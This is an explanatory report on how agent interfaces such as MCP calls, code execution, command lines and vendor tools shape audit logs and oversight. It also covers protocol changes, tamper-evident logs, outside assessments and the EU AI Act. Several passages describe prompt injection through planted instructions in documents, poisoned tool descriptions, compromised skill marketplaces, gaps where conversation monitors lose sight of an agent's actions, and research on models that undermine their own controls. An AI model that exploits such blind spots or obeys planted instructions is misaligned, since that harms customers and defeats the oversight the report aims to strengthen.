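| User's organisation | Did the agent change the right customer's record, and who asked it to? | Logs of its own software and accounts |
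| Model vendor | Does the model make the same mistake for many customers? | Requests to its model and activity on its own servers, within the limits of its contracts |
| Outside auditor | Does the record support what the company says? | Only what is public |
| Regulator | Did the company meet its legal duties? | What is public, and whatever the law lets it demand |

### One task through four interfaces

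Suppose Maria, a sales manager, asks an agent to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a customer's record in Salesforce. Anthropic uses nearly the same task to explain code execution. Whatever the interface, the agent has to read a document and update a record. Drive and Salesforce may each log these actions, but what else is logged depends on the interface.

With direct MCP calls, the model requests the document and the host program adds the full text to the conversation. The model then writes the text out again in the update. This repetition wastes tokens, but it lets a reviewer compare what the model read with what it wrote.

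When the model calls the same MCP tools through code, it writes a short program that fetches the transcript and passes it straight to Salesforce. The conversation contains the program and anything it printed, which may be only "record updated". The program still makes both MCP calls, so the servers can log them as before.

With a command line, one command can download the transcript and pass it to another that updates the record, without producing any MCP messages for a gateway to check. The traffic to Google and Salesforce is encrypted, so the company's network equipment can normally show only which services the computer contacted. The commands also tend to run with Maria's own credentials, in which case Salesforce's history shows that Maria changed the record even if the agent did it. Telling Maria's changes from the agent's matters more as agents do more of the work. Honeycomb, which sells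 software for monitoring computer systems, says in Model Context Protocol's release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

With a vendor's built-in tool, the vendor's servers contact Drive and Salesforce directly, so the traffic never crosses the company's network. The vendor may have a very complete record of that traffic, but the company has to rely on the vendor for a copy.

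| Interface | Conversation log | Company's gateway | Histories in Drive and Salesforce | Other possible log, and who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct MCP calls | Both calls, the transcript and the update | Both calls | Two actions by an app that Maria approved | MCP server log (whoever runs the server) |
| Code that calls MCP tools | The program and what it printed | Both calls, if the sandbox's traffic passes through it | The same | Sandbox log (whoever runs the sandbox) |
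| Command line | The commands and what they printed | At most the services contacted | Often two actions by Maria | Operating system log (the company) |
| Vendor's built-in tool | Whatever the vendor returns | Nothing | Two actions by the vendor's app | Server log (the vendor) |

The company can read its own gateway's log and usually the histories of its Drive and Salesforce accounts. It can also read the conversation log if its host program saves one. The model vendor has the same conversation text for as long as it keeps customers' requests. An auditor or regulator has to get any of these records from one of the other parties.

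The table shows what each interface lets a product record, but a product may keep much less. Model Context Protocol's specification only recommends that host programs log tool use for audits. The US National Security Agency's security guidance on the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), reports that many products keep no logs or record only minimal details. An open format therefore doesn't produce an audit trail by itself, but it makes one easier to build because one gateway can log calls from many vendors' agents in the same way.

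Of these records, only the conversation is likely to show why an agent acted. If the agent changed the customer's bank details because of instructions planted in the transcript, Salesforce's history would show a valid update from an approved account. To find the cause, a reviewer would need to see what the model had read just before the update.

### Steps that leave the conversation

Suppose Maria wants the same done for 200 meetings. With direct calls, the conversation would contain 400 tool calls and 200 transcripts. With code execution, it might contain a 15-line program and the message "200 records updated". A badly written program could print that message even if three of the updates had failed. The MCP servers would still receive 400 calls, and their responses would show the three errors.

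Code execution therefore removes evidence from the place where reviewers are most likely to look and hides it from monitoring software that reads an agent's conversation. A sandbox log can restore this evidence, but it has to include the program as it ran, every tool call with its arguments and outcome, every outside connection, and the credentials used. The company also has to store the log outside the sandbox, where the program can't edit it. Anthropic lists monitoring as a requirement for code execution, along with isolation and limits on computing resources, but a developer still has to set it up.

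Keeping data away from the model also protects against planted instructions, which can't mislead a model that never reads the transcript containing them. Anthropic presents the method partly as a way to protect privacy. In its example, a program copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce. The host program replaces each email address and phone number with a placeholder before the model can read it, and restores the real value when the data goes to Salesforce.

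An auditor who reads that conversation finds only placeholders. To learn which customers the agent affected, the auditor needs the lookup table that links placeholders to real values. Logging the real values instead would create a second copy of the customer data, which someone could steal. One compromise is to log only a hash of each document and leave the document where it is. The auditor can then use the hash to confirm which version the agent used, provided somebody has kept that version.

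Researchers who automate laboratories face a similar problem. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a community roadmap from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recommends recording the source of data when it is captured. For Maria's agent, that would mean logging the transcript's version when the program reads it, since a colleague may edit the file the next day.

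Other ways of saving tokens have smaller effects on what overseers can see. If a host program loads tool descriptions on demand, the model may read different descriptions in different runs. After an attack through a poisoned description, an investigator needs the exact text that the model read, which the server may have changed since. Caching complicates this further. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, warns that a poisoned description in a shared cache reaches every agent that uses the cache until the copy expires, which takes five minutes in the specification's weather example. When software replays a saved plan without calling the model, overseers have no new conversation to review.

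### Tool names that a gateway can check

The July 2026 version of MCP made it easier for companies to control calls as they happen. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten database queries a minute and block test machines from making any in a certain region. To enforce this under earlier versions, the company's gateway had to decrypt each request and search the whole message for the tool's name and arguments. Körbächer says that in most cases he has seen, companies never wrote such rules, and MCP traffic went through unchecked.

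The tool's name is now in a header, where ordinary web equipment can match it. A server's developer can also mark a parameter to be copied into its own header. If the tool `execute_sql` has a marked `region` parameter, a call for the western United States carries the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`, and a gateway can block or count calls by region.

For Maria's task, the headers would show that an agent called a tool such as `update_record`. They wouldn't show the customer or the new text unless the server's developer had marked those parameters. The specification advises against marking passwords or personal data, because any equipment along the way can read the headers. A company that wants to know what data an agent used still has to log the message body.

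The headers can also mislead a gateway that trusts them without checking, because only the July version requires servers to reject requests whose headers don't match the body. Model Context Protocol's detailed proposal therefore recommends that gateways reject requests that use an older version. Körbächer adds that a value with accents, such as "São Paulo", arrives encoded, so a rule that looks for the plain name will miss it.

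Even when the header and body match, both may be wrong. A model that has read planted instructions can put another customer's identifier in the body, and the host program will copy it into the header. The proposal says gateways and servers must check such values against the user's permissions before granting access.

Header checks apply only to remote servers. With a local server, the company depends on the log that the host program keeps.

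### Logging moves out of the protocol

The July version of MCP deprecates the protocol's logging feature, which lets a server send messages about its work to the host program. Deprecation means that developers should stop adopting the feature and that a later version may remove it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) gives July 2027 as the earliest date for removal. According to Model Context Protocol's guide to its Python library, "Nothing in-protocol replaces" the feature.

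The Model Context Protocol project justified removing the old feature by saying that better tools already exist. Local servers can write to the error output that every program has. For remote servers, the project suggests OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from many programs in a common form. According to the proposal, the feature added work for every developer, brought little benefit, and can be removed with hardly any effect on security.

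Each server's developer decided what the old log messages reported, and nobody checked them, so they were never an audit trail. But they reached the host program over the same connection as the tool's results, even when another company ran the server. OpenTelemetry data goes wherever the server's owner sends it, so a company that wants logs from an outside server now has to ask for them or require them in the contract.

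The new version makes it easier to match logs held by different companies. Model Context Protocol (2026) fixes the names of three fields that carry tracing information. The most important holds an identifier that starts in the host program and travels with the tool call to the MCP server, and from there to any service the server calls. If the identifier for Maria's task ends in 4736, her company could ask the operator of the Salesforce server for every log entry with that identifier and match them with its own. This works only if everyone along the way passes the identifier on and keeps the entries, and the specification doesn't require either.

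### Requests without sessions

The July version removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Investigators can therefore no longer group an agent's calls to one server by session ID. They have to rely on the tracing identifier, the access credential, or labels that the agent passes from one call to the next, such as a shopping basket's number.

Losing session IDs limits oversight less than it might seem, because the IDs linked calls to each other but not to a person. The NSA noted in its May guidance that the protocol left it to developers to connect a session with an identity. The labels that replace sessions are visible in a call's arguments, so they appear in any log that includes the arguments. Each request also includes its protocol version and the sender's capabilities, which makes a log entry easier to understand on its own.

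Servers' questions to users have also become easier to trace, because a server may now ask one only while it is processing a call. To confirm a deletion, for example, the server returns the question "Delete 3 files?", and the host program repeats the call with the answer attached. The server's log can then show the approval together with the action. However, the host program supplies the answer, and the server can't verify whether it came from a person or was generated automatically by the software.

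The two attempts have different ID numbers, so a log that counts requests will show two calls for one deletion. Similarly, if the connection drops before the reply arrives, the host program has to resend the message as a new request, though the server may already have carried out the first. The NSA points out that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating a request is harmless. An auditor who finds the same transcript twice in a customer's record needs both logs to tell a retry from an agent's mistake.

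### Proving who acted and that nobody edited the log

An administrator can change an ordinary log, and so could an agent that works through the command line, if it has the user's full privileges and the log is on the same computer. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that as long as logs are unsigned and editable, the party behind an agent can deny an action such as a large payment.

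One proposal is a chain of entries, each containing a hash of the one before it. If someone changes a customer's name in entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later entry. The agent also signs each entry with a private key held by a protected part of the operating system, so nobody without the key can produce a replacement with a valid signature.

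The paper proposes a design but includes no performance tests or experience from real use. The scheme also can't reveal an action the software never logged. Comparing logs held by different organisations is a simpler check that may work better for finding such actions. For example, if Salesforce's history shows 200 updates and the agent's log shows 199, somebody has to explain the difference.

An agent's authority is harder to record than its actions. MCP's login rules can show that Maria allowed a certain program to use her Salesforce account, but not which version of the program ran or who had configured it. Zou and colleagues propose giving each agent an identity card with separately signed statements about its developer, its code, its operator and where it is running.

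Maria may also have given her approval long ago and for something else. Li and colleagues describe how approving a skill once gives it lasting permission to read and write files, download code and open network connections. In December 2025 researchers used this permission to run live ransomware through a skill. The NSA has a similar concern about MCP servers, which can change what they do after a user has approved them, often without requesting approval again. A log entry reading "approved by Maria" is therefore of limited use unless the log also records when she approved the tool and what it did at the time.

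### The case for a single owner

A proprietary interface can make several of these problems easier to solve. If one firm runs the model, the host program and the tools, it can record the whole task in one place with one set of identifiers. It can make logging compulsory, whereas MCP's maintainers can only recommend it. A customer or regulator also knows which company to ask when something goes wrong.

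The owner of a proprietary interface can review tools before listing them, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Plugins. But the major marketplaces for agent skills require no security review, according to Li and colleagues. In February 2026 attackers compromised at least 1,184 skills in one of them to steal login details. Another campaign in July reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone stopped it.

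Review helps with later oversight too. Each plugin had to declare its operations, so an auditor could compare what it did with what it had declared. By contrast, a skill doesn't have to make any binding statement of what it needs. Li and colleagues point out that neither a user nor an auditing tool can then tell whether its sandbox is strict enough.

Most of these advantages come from central control, which a company can also have when it uses an open protocol. It can send all its agents' MCP traffic through one gateway, refuse servers it hasn't reviewed, and keep the logs itself. That takes skilled staff, so a small firm may be better off with a vendor that does the work. The firm then has to accept the vendor's account of events, because it has no log of its own to check it against.

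### Audit by contract

Outsiders can inspect a closed system if its owner agrees. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to this with four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

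When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. No agent protocol would give outsiders this kind of access. Raw reasoning may help explain why an agent took the actions recorded in a log of its tool calls.

The terms also limit what the public learns. METR did the June evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Under the November agreements, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions it worked under, which at least lets readers judge how much it could see.

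Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the promise, but welcomes it because the organisations are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Both points are reasonable, because a limited inspection can still find problems, but finding none is weak evidence about anything outside its scope.

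The main difficulty for agent interfaces is scope, because the two projects study only models and the tests that OpenAI runs on them. Neither aims to check whether a customer's agent updated the right record or whether a built-in tool logged what it did. A customer could negotiate a contract that covers those questions, but few have enough bargaining power. This kind of audit also doesn't depend on a proprietary interface, because OpenAI supports MCP and could admit the same assessors even if it used only MCP.

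### What developers publish about their agents

An auditor without a contract has to rely on what developers choose to publish. The best survey of these disclosures is the AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, the *2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 prominent agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items (56%). Only four agents had their own formal safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers published far more about what their agents can do than about safety.

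The AI Agent Index reports that every developer had four weeks to correct its entry, but only 23% had responded by publication and only four provided substantive comments. Some missing items may therefore exist in places the researchers didn't find. The index also measures public documents rather than logs, so a vendor that gives its customers excellent private records could score as badly as one that keeps none.

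Even so, the index found little public information about the agents that people supervise least. It places agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5 on an autonomy scale that goes up to 5, and users have few chances to step in during a task. A log may be the only way to find out what such an agent did.

### What governments ask for

NSA's guidance, which is not binding, is the most specific official advice on MCP so far. It recommends logs that let staff trace a sequence of actions across sessions and notice repeated or malformed requests, failed logins and attempts to exceed a user's permissions. It also recommends logging source information from web headers where possible. The July version of MCP has since standardised the headers but removed sessions, so developers who follow this advice will need tracing identifiers to connect the actions.

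The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. This work could eventually produce a common way to establish whose authority an agent acts on. But companies are generally free to ignore NIST's standards unless a law or contract refers to them.

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must record events throughout their lifetime. The supplier and the company using the system must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand the supplier's logs if they give reasons.

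These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

Maria's agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that used the same tools to rank job applicants would. The Act doesn't prescribe a protocol or a log format, so a vendor could comply using either an open or a proprietary interface. Because each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, the choice of interface affects who holds the evidence. The company that uses the agent can hold most of it when the agent makes direct MCP calls, but with a built-in tool most of it stays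 with the vendor, and a regulator would have to request it from them.
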